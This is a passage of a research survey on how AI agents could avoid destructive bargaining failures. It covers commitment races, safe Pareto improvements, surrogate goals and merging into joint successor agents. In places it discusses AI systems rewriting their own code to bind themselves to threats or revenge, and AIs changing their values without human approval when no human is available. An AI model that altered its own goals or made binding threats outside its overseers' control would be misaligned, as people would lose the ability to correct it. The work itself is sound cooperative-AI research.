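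B could instead commit, still without looking, to a program that backs down when the demands clash. Suppose this flexible program demands 60 but accepts 40 if the other program is fixed at 60, and two flexible programs settle on 50 each. Let p be the probability that A's program is flexible rather than fixed. A flexible program is then worth 50p + 40(1 − p) to B, and a rigid demand of 60 is worth 60p, so the rigid demand is better only if p is above 0.8. An agent with the 70 per cent belief from the opening example would now choose the flexible program, which is worth 47 to it, compared with 42 for the rigid demand.

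Conditional programs can therefore prevent some clashes but not all, because A still has the same reason to exploit a program that backs down. If B's program had no floor at 40, A could ask for 90 and get it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives this worry as the reason two AI systems might each decide to demand 60 per cent unconditionally, even though each could promise to withdraw the demand if it clashed with the other's.

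Clifton suggests stacking the conditions, so that if two commitments clash, the agents try to resolve the clash in a second round of bargaining, and if they clash again, in a third. This could help a good deal, unless agents demand more in the first round because they expect a second.

### Beliefs instead of equilibrium

Most bargaining theory predicts a Nash equilibrium, which would rule out two agents both being sure to demand 60 in the opening example. DiGiovanni's model does not predict one, because an equilibrium requires each agent to have a good idea of the other's strategy, and in the model each agent has a reason not to learn the other's strategy before it commits.

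The usual defence is that rational agents will come to know each other anyway. Game theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, players who keep learning from each other's moves end up close to an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that each agent's belief about the current dispute is what matters. A may have a long record of B's past dealings, but that record doesn't determine what B will do this time, because B made those choices for lower stakes, against other opponents, and with beliefs it has since revised.

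A might be able to predict B by asking what A itself would do in B's place. This works if all rational agents reason alike, but they may fall into several clusters, each with its own sensible way of reasoning. A could then predict B well only if both belonged to the same cluster. This fits the earlier evidence that agents built by one developer share norms more often than agents built by different developers.

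DiGiovanni proposes that researchers ask what each agent could plausibly believe and which choice would look best to it given those beliefs. However, almost any outcome follows from some set of beliefs, whereas an equilibrium model makes definite predictions. DiGiovanni's approach is therefore useful only if somebody can measure what real agents believe about each other or find good reasons to expect some beliefs over others.

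### Would capable agents see the danger?

Many people doubt that highly capable agents would destroy what they are competing for because both rushed to commit. The case against expecting commitment races is that such agents would foresee the danger, could delay committing, and would converge on one way of making decisions that leads them all to make fair demands.

Each agent in the opening example estimated the risk of a clash at 30 per cent and judged it worth taking. Foreseeing a clash prevents it only if this changes the beliefs or payoffs that made the risk seem worth taking.

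Kokotajlo adds that the race to commit may keep agents from becoming wise enough in time. They have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, but the pressure to commit works against this, so when they bind themselves they may know less about bargaining than people do. DiGiovanni doubts that skill at solving problems alone, or problems where everyone wants the same result, would carry over to bargaining. He also warns that people could build bad commitments into early systems.

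Brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo doubts that this means capable AI agents will avoid them too. An AI system could commit itself to lifelong revenge by changing its code, which a person can't do, and it could prove the change to others. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and some may not expect to meet many other powerful agents, so reputation would restrain them less. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, a threat that was harmless only because she couldn't bind herself to carry it out.

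DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and that extreme demands won't be the norm because a wider range of opponents accepts fair ones. But he thinks people are too confident in ruling out exceptions.

### Could they simply wait?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) On this view, an agent only needs to commit before it reads the other's commitment, and because it chooses when to read it, it can think for as long as it likes first. The post is mainly about agents that never communicate and influence each other only by predicting or simulating each other's actions, but the argument would apply to any agent that can block incoming messages.

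Two agents that wait like this still commit without seeing each other's demands, so the post adds a way to limit the damage. Each agent decides on a share and destroys any excess the other takes, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short. Small overlaps then cause small losses. If both agents commit to 51 per cent, for example, each ends up with 47.

By the same rule, two demands of 60 would leave each agent with 20 instead of nothing. But this also makes demanding 60 more attractive. In the opening example, that demand would be worth 48 instead of 42, and an agent would prefer it to demanding 40 whenever it put the chance of a low demand from the other agent above one half, instead of two thirds.

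Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its policy, yielding to any opponent that made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because it saves the agent from a fight and can't have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, an agent can gain by making itself immovable before it learns of their exceptions, and the race to become immovable resumes.

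One commenter had a good answer to this, which is that refusing to yield is meant to deter agents from becoming immovable in the first place. If most of the immovable opponents an agent meets were once ordinary agents that made themselves immovable to gain an advantage, the agent should refuse to yield to any of them, so that becoming immovable no longer helps. This works only if agents can anticipate the refusal when they decide whether to become immovable.

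Waiting is also difficult because thinking about a bargaining problem includes thinking about the other side, and a good enough guess about its demand may influence an agent as much as seeing the demand would. The author came to doubt that agents could reliably avoid this influence. If other agents can watch an agent think, as Kokotajlo supposes in some cases, each extra day of thought gives those others another day to commit first.

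### Would they converge on one way of deciding?

If each agent knows that the other runs exactly the same decision procedure on the same information, each knows that the other will make the same demand. When they are dividing 100, both therefore demand 50 and get it, because if both demanded 60 they would get nothing. Under some decision theories (accounts of how a rational agent should choose), an agent should reason this way even when its choice has no causal effect on the other's.

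Full similarity isn't necessary. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability s that the other will mirror its choice, and that it will otherwise demand 40 or 60 with the original probabilities. Demanding 60 is then worth 42(1 − s), which is less than the safe 40 once s is above about 5 per cent. More similarity is needed when the higher demand could gain more. An agent that expects all the others to settle for 10 could get 90 from them, and would ask for half only if s were above 44 per cent.

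DiGiovanni gives several reasons why similarity between agents might be low. Two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts in their calculations. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent has met. An agent that developed among others who gave in easily may have learned to demand a lot, while one that developed among others who fought back may have learned to be careful.

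It is also unclear whether agents will converge on a theory that counts similarity as a reason. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its choices can still use McAfee's program, because its code causally affects the other program, which reads it. Such agents can therefore get many of the benefits often attributed to other theories. DiGiovanni also cites evidence that some reinforcement learning methods, which train a system by rewarding it, favour causal reasoning.

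A related proposal, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, is to commit to a fair demand and apply Yudkowsky's acceptance rule to unfair demands from the other side. It works if nearly everyone adopts it and has the same idea of fairness, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. But to avoid being exploited, you chose your policy without responding to theirs, and they may have done the same with a less generous demand. The Fair Policy is a sensible choice for one agent, but it doesn't guarantee that two agents will agree.

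### The dispute over updatelessness

Much of this debate concerns updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it received a piece of information, even if another plan looks better afterwards. Suppose someone tosses a coin and will pay you $10,000 on tails, but only if you would have handed over $100 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

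Such an agent is attractive for bargaining because it shouldn't need to rush. It can spend years thinking and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. It can also learn what the other side demands without having to give in, since it doesn't have to let that knowledge change its behaviour.

Kokotajlo sees a danger in the same feature. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong reason to do it early, when they know little.

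DiGiovanni accepts part of the optimistic argument. If two agents are about to go to war only because one of them had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an open-minded form of updatelessness could prevent the war, because that agent's past self would have wanted it to take the solution into account. This would cover some versions of Kokotajlo's example.

Being updateless wouldn't help in the opening example, where neither agent overlooked anything and each demanded 60 because of what it expected the other to do. If both ignore the other's demand when choosing their own, they are back to choosing simultaneously, and the result depends on their initial beliefs, which need not match. An agent may also find it hard to prove that it is updateless, since acting on new information works well almost everywhere else and others will expect the agent to do so.

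These replies show that capability alone doesn't determine whether capable agents will fight, because each proposed way of avoiding conflict works only if the other agent uses it too or can be relied on to respond to it. More intelligence could help agents find such arrangements, but it could equally help one of them take advantage of the other's caution.

### Timing and delay

The research agenda describes the simplest way AI systems could make incompatible commitments in practice. Two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand during that delay and discover afterwards that their demands conflict.

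Clashes become more likely as verification takes longer. In a rough calculation, each agent becomes ready to commit at a random moment within the same ten days. It then locks in 60, unless it has already verified that the other has done so, in which case it accepts 40. The agents clash in less than 1 per cent of cases if verification takes an hour, 19 per cent if it takes a day, and 75 per cent if it takes five days.

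Faster verification isn't a complete remedy, because it also makes going first a surer way to win, which gives both agents a reason to hurry. If both are ready within two days instead of ten, a one-day delay again produces a clash in 75 per cent of cases. Whether a clash occurs depends on the length of the delay relative to the gap between the two commitments.

If incompatible commitments are an important cause of fights, fights should be most common when two agents gain the power to bind themselves at about the same time and can't quickly check each other's commitments. When one agent visibly commits much earlier, the usual result should be a lopsided deal without a fight. Making commitments faster to check should reduce fights between agents that are willing to look, but it should help little when agents expect that looking will lead others to demand more from them. Agents should also fight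 more often when they are confident that others will back down, or when they lose little if negotiations fail. Full information about each other's costs should eliminate fights that come from hidden costs, but not fights that come from incompatible commitments.

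## Commitments that make failed bargaining less costly

Two agents whose demands might clash can agree in advance on what happens if they do. In the earlier example, each agent locked in a demand for 60 of the 100, and both got nothing. Suppose they had agreed to settle any clash with a simulated contest instead of a fight, and each had an even chance of winning the 100. Each would then get 50 on average, even though neither lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of a fair split.

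The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces these ideas to unpublished work Caspar Oesterheld did in 2016 at the Center, a research organisation that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed a general theory, which they called "safe Pareto improvements".

### What makes an improvement safe

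In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. The table gives the payoffs when both countries have armies.

| | Second country demands | Second country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
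| First country holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also send its leader without raising an army. If neither had an army, conflicting demands would do no harm, and each country would get 1. But a country without an army loses 5 if the other has one, so by default both raise armies and risk a war.

The two parliaments can remove that risk without knowing what their representatives will do. Each tells its representative not to use the army, and to treat conflicting demands by the two leaders as if they were worth −3. The instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one. The representatives now face the same table of payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the leaders now make conflicting demands with no armies present, and each country gets 1 instead of −3, while the value of every other outcome is unchanged.

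Formally, let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play the game Γ, and let u give the principals' real payoffs. A new game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal. The improvement is strict if at least one principal has some chance of doing better.

The certainty depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each side's payoffs. The second assumption requires each representative to care about the payoffs in its instructions. A representative that secretly took into account that a clash would no longer harm its country would demand the desert more often.

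A safe Pareto improvement doesn't select an agreement, so the parties don't need a shared standard of fairness. They also don't need to agree on what would happen without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this advantage with the game of Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see tossing a coin to decide who swerves as a gain, and a driver who does expect to swerve has good reason to deny it. In the desert example, both countries can accept the new instructions whatever they expect to happen.

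The forecast affects only the size of the gain. In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative makes a demand with probability 1/4, so war occurs one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

### Surrogate goals

A threat can do damage even if only one side makes demands. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. The advertising would cost Bob $1,000. If the agent refuses half the time and Alice always carries out her threat, the advertising costs Bob $500 and Alice $50 on average.

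In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann proposed that an agent should adopt an extra, otherwise meaningless goal to attract such threats.

1. Before anyone threatens his agent, Bob makes it care about Alice burning $100 just as much as it cares about her spending $100 on the advertising.
2. He lets Alice verify the change.
3. Alice threatens to burn $100. This would cost her as much as the advertising and is just as likely to make the agent give in.
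4. If the agent gives in, the result is the same as before. If it refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob loses nothing.

Bob's expected loss from carried-out threats falls from $500 to zero. His agent is no tougher than before, so Alice has no reason to object, but she also has no reason to switch threats, because both work equally well. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent respond to the surrogate threat as it would to a real one that cost the threatener slightly more. If burning $100 has the same effect as spending $105 on advertising, Alice will prefer to burn the money. A larger margin could make up for any doubt she has about whether the agent cares about the surrogate threat, but it also makes Bob cheaper to threaten.

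Setting the margin is hard because, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. If Bob sets the margin too low, Alice will still threaten him with advertising. If he sets it too high, he may attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

### Simulated contests and higher demands

When both sides make demands, they can agree to replace a fight with a trusted simulation of it. Each agent first chooses its demand as it normally would. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the prize. If not, they honour the simulation's result, as in Powell's solution for indivisible prizes. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

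DiGiovanni treats this as one kind of renegotiation. A renegotiation program follows its agent's original strategy unless the other agent also uses such a program and their original strategies would lead to conflict. In that case, each program proposes an improvement, and the programs carry it out if their proposals match. The improvement may be modest. In one of his examples, two agents that fail to agree still fight for control, but neither sets off a doomsday device.

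For any fixed pair of demands, replacing a real fight with a simulated contest can only help, but it may also change what the agents demand. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the other will ask for 40 and a 35 per cent chance that it will ask for 60. A real fight leaves both with nothing, while a simulated contest is worth 50 to each.

| Own demand | Expected payoff if clashes lead to a fight | Expected payoff if clashes lead to a simulated contest |
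|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 39 | 56.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

The agent asks for 40 without the contest, but does much better by asking for 60 when there is one. Even demanding all 100, which used to get the agent nothing, now gets it 50, so it has no reason to ask for less than 50.

This could make the other agent reject the contest. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that its opponent will ask for only 40. A demand of 60 is then worth 54 to it without the contest, and 59 with it if the opponent's demands stay the same. But if the contest leads the opponent to ask for at least 50, a demand of 60 always causes a clash and is worth only 50, so the agent does better by keeping the threat of a real fight. The same is true of any agent that thinks the chance of its opponent asking for only 40 is above five sixths.

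### Two ways to hold demands steady

An agent will therefore want some assurance that taking part won't lead the other agent to demand more. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that could provide it.

- Participation independence: the agent's demand is the same as it would have been if the other agent hadn't taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent's demand is the same as it would have been if, before choosing it, the agent had known that the other wouldn't take part.

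An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose the agent in the table must choose one demand before it learns whether the other agent accepts simulated contests. If the other accepts them with probability r, a demand of 60 is worth 39 + 17.5r, which is more than 40 once r is above about 6 per cent. The agent will then lock in 60 even if the other is very unlikely to take part. Here is how that policy compares with two others.

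| Demand if the other takes part | Demand if it doesn't | Demand if the agent had known in advance that it wouldn't | Participation independence | Foreknowledge independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | No | No |

The policy in the middle row doesn't penalise the other agent for taking part, since that agent would have faced a demand of 60 anyway. This is the argument that participation independence is enough. But the policy makes the agent using it more dangerous to agents that stay out. If it meets an opponent that rejects simulated contests and demands 60, they have a real fight, which its old demand of 40 would have prevented.

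Foreknowledge independence rules this out. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider it important, but he finds the exact argument for it less clear and leaves open whether agents need it.

A principal can satisfy both conditions by letting an agent that still has something to lose choose the demand. The countries in the desert example did this by telling their representatives to treat a harmless clash as a war. Likewise, a principal could let an agent that values a simulated contest at 0 choose its demand. That agent would still ask for 40, while the principal would get 50 from any clash.

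The order of decisions matters. If the principal fixes the demand before giving its agent the new values, it chooses the demand already knowing that a clash will be harmless.

### A guarantee for agents with their own beliefs

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principals don't assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether agents that do assign such probabilities would choose to renegotiate.

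As in program equilibrium, the players know all the payoffs and simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code. But each player only has to choose the program that is best according to its own beliefs, a condition called subjective equilibrium.

In their running example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This happens if each assistant is confident that the other will give way.

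Renegotiation programs could move them to slot 3, but only if both propose it. To make a match more likely, each program can name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one, and that set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. Otherwise, the programs keep their original choices.

The guarantee is based on each player's lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the meeting example, this is 1 for both principals. The combination of these payoffs, here (1, 1), is called the Pareto meet minimum. If a subjective equilibrium leaves some player below this minimum, then under the theorem's assumptions, every player has an extended program that it considers at least as good as its original one, and together the extended programs give everyone at least the minimum.

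This is a weaker guarantee than the simulated contest seemed to offer. When two agents divide 100 and any split is possible, the worst Pareto-optimal outcome for each is to get nothing. A fight that destroys only the prize leaves them no worse off than that, so the theorem gives no extra protection. If each agent also loses 30 in the fight, the theorem raises the lower bound from −30 to 0. It can therefore protect agents from losses beyond the prize, but it doesn't guarantee them a share of the prize.

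### What carries the proof

The proof extends each assistant's set of acceptable outcomes with fallbacks that bring the other assistant up to its minimum payoff but no higher. If the second assistant accepts none of the first's new fallbacks, nothing changes. If it accepts one, the first assistant does at least as well as before. The same reasoning applies to the second assistant. Once both have extended their sets, the sets overlap at an outcome that gives each assistant at least 1.

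Offering a fallback helps the first assistant only if the second doesn't respond by refusing an option the first prefers. Suppose the first assistant sees a 40 per cent chance that the second will accept slot 1 and otherwise expects no meeting. Its expected payoff is 1.2. Adding slot 3 as a fallback raises this to 1.8 if the second assistant's behaviour stays the same. But if the second assistant stops accepting slot 1 when it sees the fallback, the first gets only 1, less than the 1.2 it could expect without offering the fallback.

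DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that each player is certain the others won't punish the extension in this way. They reason that the second assistant gains nothing by forcing the first to use the fallback, since it gets 1 from either slot 1 or slot 3.

But it loses nothing either, and by holding out it might get slot 2. DiGiovanni now accepts this objection, which he credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden, and says the algorithm needs revising. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder when they see it. An agent that held out because of the fallback would then lose it.

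A second assumption is that each player believes agents that never renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program exactly as they would treat its original strategy. This could fail if agents judge each other by crude categories. For example, an agent that avoids reading its opponents' code closely, for fear of being exploited, might still notice that an opponent accepts safe Pareto improvements and demand more from it.

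The remaining assumptions seem less troublesome. The shared rule for picking from the overlap doesn't create a new dispute, because players can offset any bias in it by changing their sets. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't require players to choose their programs simultaneously, though he wants to check this more carefully.

However, the theorem shows only that players never expect to do worse with the extended program. In some cases they are indifferent, so they are sure to adopt it only if they break ties in its favour.

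Allowing more rounds of renegotiation doesn't guarantee a better result. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for almost any bargaining problem and any fixed number of rounds, players can hold beliefs that leave everyone barely above the minimum. With these beliefs, each player expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last round, so each makes only tiny concessions before then.

### Rival improvements

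Agents that agree to avoid a fight may still disagree about what should replace it. Suppose A would win a real fight 60 per cent of the time. A wants a simulation that reflects this, while B wants a fair coin toss. Both agents prefer either option to fighting, but if each accepts only its preferred option, they will fight anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem.

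Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often the problem might arise, using 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. In their approach, the players first commit to real actions that depend on the result of a symbolic "token" game, then play that game, for example by writing moves on paper. The token game must have the same strategic structure as the original game, so that players make the same choices in both.

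Such an improvement existed in 9 per cent of the games, rising to 46 per cent when the players could also commit to paying each other. But most of the improvements with payments could strictly benefit only one player. Where both could gain, payments also made the choice between improvements more contentious, because they allowed one player to take gains from the other. Agents with authority to pay each other should therefore find more ways to reduce the harm from failed bargaining, but also disagree more about which to choose. Games with random payoffs may not resemble real disputes, so the percentages are a better guide to the effect of payments than to how often real agents could find an improvement.

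The same paper proposes that the agents sell an outsider the amount that conflict would waste. In the division of 100, the agents would still state their demands, but they would always use the full 100 and give the outsider whatever those demands would have wasted. Suppose each demands 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3. Two demands of 40 waste 20, and two demands of 60 waste the whole 100, so the outsider can expect to receive 18.8 on average. If it pays that much in advance and the agents share the money equally, each gains 9.4.

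This also removes the temptation that the simulated contest created. Every demand, including a demand for 100, becomes worth exactly 9.4 more, so none becomes more attractive compared with the others. But the agents need a way to pay, and they must make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to clash. They must also keep the price hidden until they have made their demands, since it reveals what the outsider expects them to do.

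An improvement on the default may not be the best choice available. A parliament that can give its representative any instruction might do even better by telling it to always demand the desert. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close it by considering improvements on any program a player might choose, which is why their theorem needs assumptions about beliefs.

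### Checking what an agent would have done

Checking participation independence requires knowing what an agent would have demanded without the simulated contest. If the agent demands 60, its opponent can't tell from the demand alone whether it would otherwise have demanded 40. In the 2024 model, the opponent can find out by reading the agent's program and working out how it responds to others. Outside the model, that may be impossible. Foreknowledge independence is even harder to check, because it concerns what the agent would have chosen if its beliefs had been different before there was a program to read.

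Part of the difficulty of verifying commitments may be avoidable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify after the fact. Others can see whether an agent took the action that a token game called for, but not whether a representative really cared about the payoffs in its instructions.

DiGiovanni suggests another way to use surrogate goals. If a principal gives its agent the surrogate goal and then delegates the whole negotiation to it, opponents might only have to verify the change of goal. He lists this as a research question.

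### Would capable agents do this without help?

Each side benefits if failed bargaining does less harm, so capable agents might arrange this themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but he isn't confident enough to leave it to them, because earlier decisions by people or less capable systems could rule it out.

Some decisions would prevent an agent from making the commitment at all. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception that allows the system to adopt one when no human is available to consult.

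Other decisions would leave an agent able to make the commitment but give its opponents less reason to accept it. If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, a demand locked in during a race could permanently stop them from working, even if the agent later became more intelligent. The case for outside help is therefore strongest for decisions that agents will make early and can't reverse, and weaker for those they can reconsider once they understand the problem.

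### What current language models can do

Language models can imitate a surrogate goal reasonably well with the right setup. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat, such as spreading rumours about a restaurant and burning the same amount of money. They wanted the modified agent to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the real one.

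Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on example responses worked best, and a three-step method worked almost as well. In that method, one call to the model detects a surrogate threat, a second rewrites it as a real threat, and a third responds to the rewritten version. The third call's input doesn't mention surrogate goals. The researchers also fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step, with broadly similar results.

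The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. These changes are unwanted because the surrogate goal is meant only for responding to threats. An agent should not, for example, waste its principal's resources on stopping an art installation from burning banknotes.

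These results come from old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the tests had no live threatener that could choose between the two threats. They show that an agent can treat the threats alike, but not that others would believe this and switch threats. The models also needed special instructions to resist pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Without them, even strong models often gave in to such threats as readily as to real ones.

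Reasoning about when to use such commitments seems harder. DiGiovanni reports from experience in the April 2026 agenda that current models are mostly poor at it, even with plenty of background material, though they help with some tasks. The agenda's planned tests would check whether models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, overlook such improvements when they would clearly help, or make confident mistakes about other agents' incentives. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

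DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, adds guidance on which responses count as unambiguously bad, since an agent can have legitimate reasons to refuse a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group has published initial work on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and is building a benchmark for reasoning about them. The update gives no failure rates and describes progress as limited by a staff shortage.

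If these ideas are right, commitments of this kind should do more to reduce the damage from failed bargaining than to make it rarer. Agents will probably still make incompatible demands about as often as before, or more often if a less harmful substitute for fighting tempts them to ask for more. The damage should stay low when both agents adopt the same substitute before they choose their demands and each can check that the other didn't raise its demand as a result.

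Bargaining failures are likely to remain harmful when only one agent accepts such a substitute, especially if that agent raised its demand because it expected the other to accept it too. They are also likely to remain harmful when agents committed to their demands early, or when the available substitutes favour different sides. Even when agents can't agree on how to share the prize, they will probably find it easier to avoid damage beyond losing it.

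## Bargaining over goals and joint successors

Two agents could also remove their conflict of interest by adopting the same compromise goal, or by building a successor that serves them both and handing it everything they control. On the shared cluster, for example, the institute and the retailer would replace their agents with one jointly designed scheduler.

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this in *trade or merge?* (2008), starting from a comparison with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside the merged company pursue their own interests.

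AIs might escape agency costs by merging into an agent whose goal they choose. They would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then transfer all their information and assets to it. They would have to verify its goal only once, while building it, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The commitment problems that Fearon described would also disappear, since no separate party would remain to break a promise.

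Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt one combined goal, with a trusted third party checking the changes. That process might stop at two large groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

### Choosing the weights

The successor in Dai's proposal maximises the expected value of

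w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard justification for this form. If the parties hold the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some choice of weights. His theorem leaves open which weights to choose.

An example in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how bargaining over the weights can amount to bargaining over the outcome. Alice and Bob own a robot that can split a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot maximises the weighted sum of their utilities, with weight w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob. This sum is 30w if Alice gets the whole cake, 20 if they share it, and 30(1 − w) if Bob gets it all. The robot therefore gives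 Alice everything if w is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if w is below 1/3, and splits the cake in between.

Equal weights don't settle the matter, because the scale of each utility is arbitrary. If Alice multiplies her utilities by 3, the robot scores giving her the whole cake at 45 and splitting it at 40, so she gets it all. Bob can then multiply his own utilities by 3 to restore the split, or by 9 to get the whole cake.

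The parties could agree on a common scale, such as setting each side's disagreement payoff to 0 and its best possible payoff to 1. On the cluster, equal weights applied to the original numbers gave the institute every block, for payoffs of (10, 0). After rescaling by the best payoffs, 10 and 4, equal weights give the retailer eight blocks, for payoffs of (2, 4), at the opposite end of the range. Each side therefore prefers a different scale, and the agents must bargain over that too.

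No choice of weights selects a compromise for the cluster either. If the institute's weight on the original numbers is above 1/3, it gets every block, and if it is below 1/3, the retailer gets eight. At exactly 1/3, all non-wasteful divisions tie. The agents could reach the Nash solution of (5, 2.5) on average by drawing the weights by lottery, with a 3/8 chance of a weight that favours the institute and a 5/8 chance of one that favours the retailer. They should hand over their machines before the draw, because a loser that still had its machines could reopen the dispute.

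Two months after the original proposal, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a starker case. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if the chances were 90 and 89 per cent, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but a successor that maximises expected utility can't rank a toss between two outcomes above both of them. Dai inferred that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one.

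Tossing the coin before building the successor seems to solve this, because the successor can then be an ordinary maximiser of whichever goal won. Dai also thought that each AI should insist on close to an even chance of success, but whether it should depends on its alternatives. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of reaching its goal without a merger gains from any merger that offers it a higher chance.

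### When the parties hold different beliefs

Dai's first version of the merger averaged the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities, which can make both worse off by their own estimates. Suppose two AIs find a locked safe, and trying a combination costs $1. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. On its own, each AI would try its combination, because it expects 2.7 from doing so. A successor with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge.

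In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) keep the two sets of beliefs separate. They return to the cake and suppose that Alice is 90 per cent sure it will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green. Each then expects 27 (0.9 × 30), compared with 20 from always splitting it, and no fixed pair of weights can give both of them 27.

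Their theorem identifies the policies that can. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, the successor always picks the action that maximises

w₁·P₁·E₁ + w₂·P₂·E₂

P₁ is the probability the first party's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, given the successor's actions. E₁ is the utility the first party would now expect from the action, judged by its beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. Each party's influence therefore grows or shrinks according to how well its beliefs predicted the successor's observations.

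If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become proportional to 0.45 and 0.05. Alice's share of the total weight rises to 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60 per cent sure, her share would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. When the parties agree about everything, the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula applies.

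The successor in effect settles a bet between its owners. It could open Dai's safe in the same way, by trying both combinations and giving the contents to the party whose guess worked. Each party would still expect 2.7, as before.

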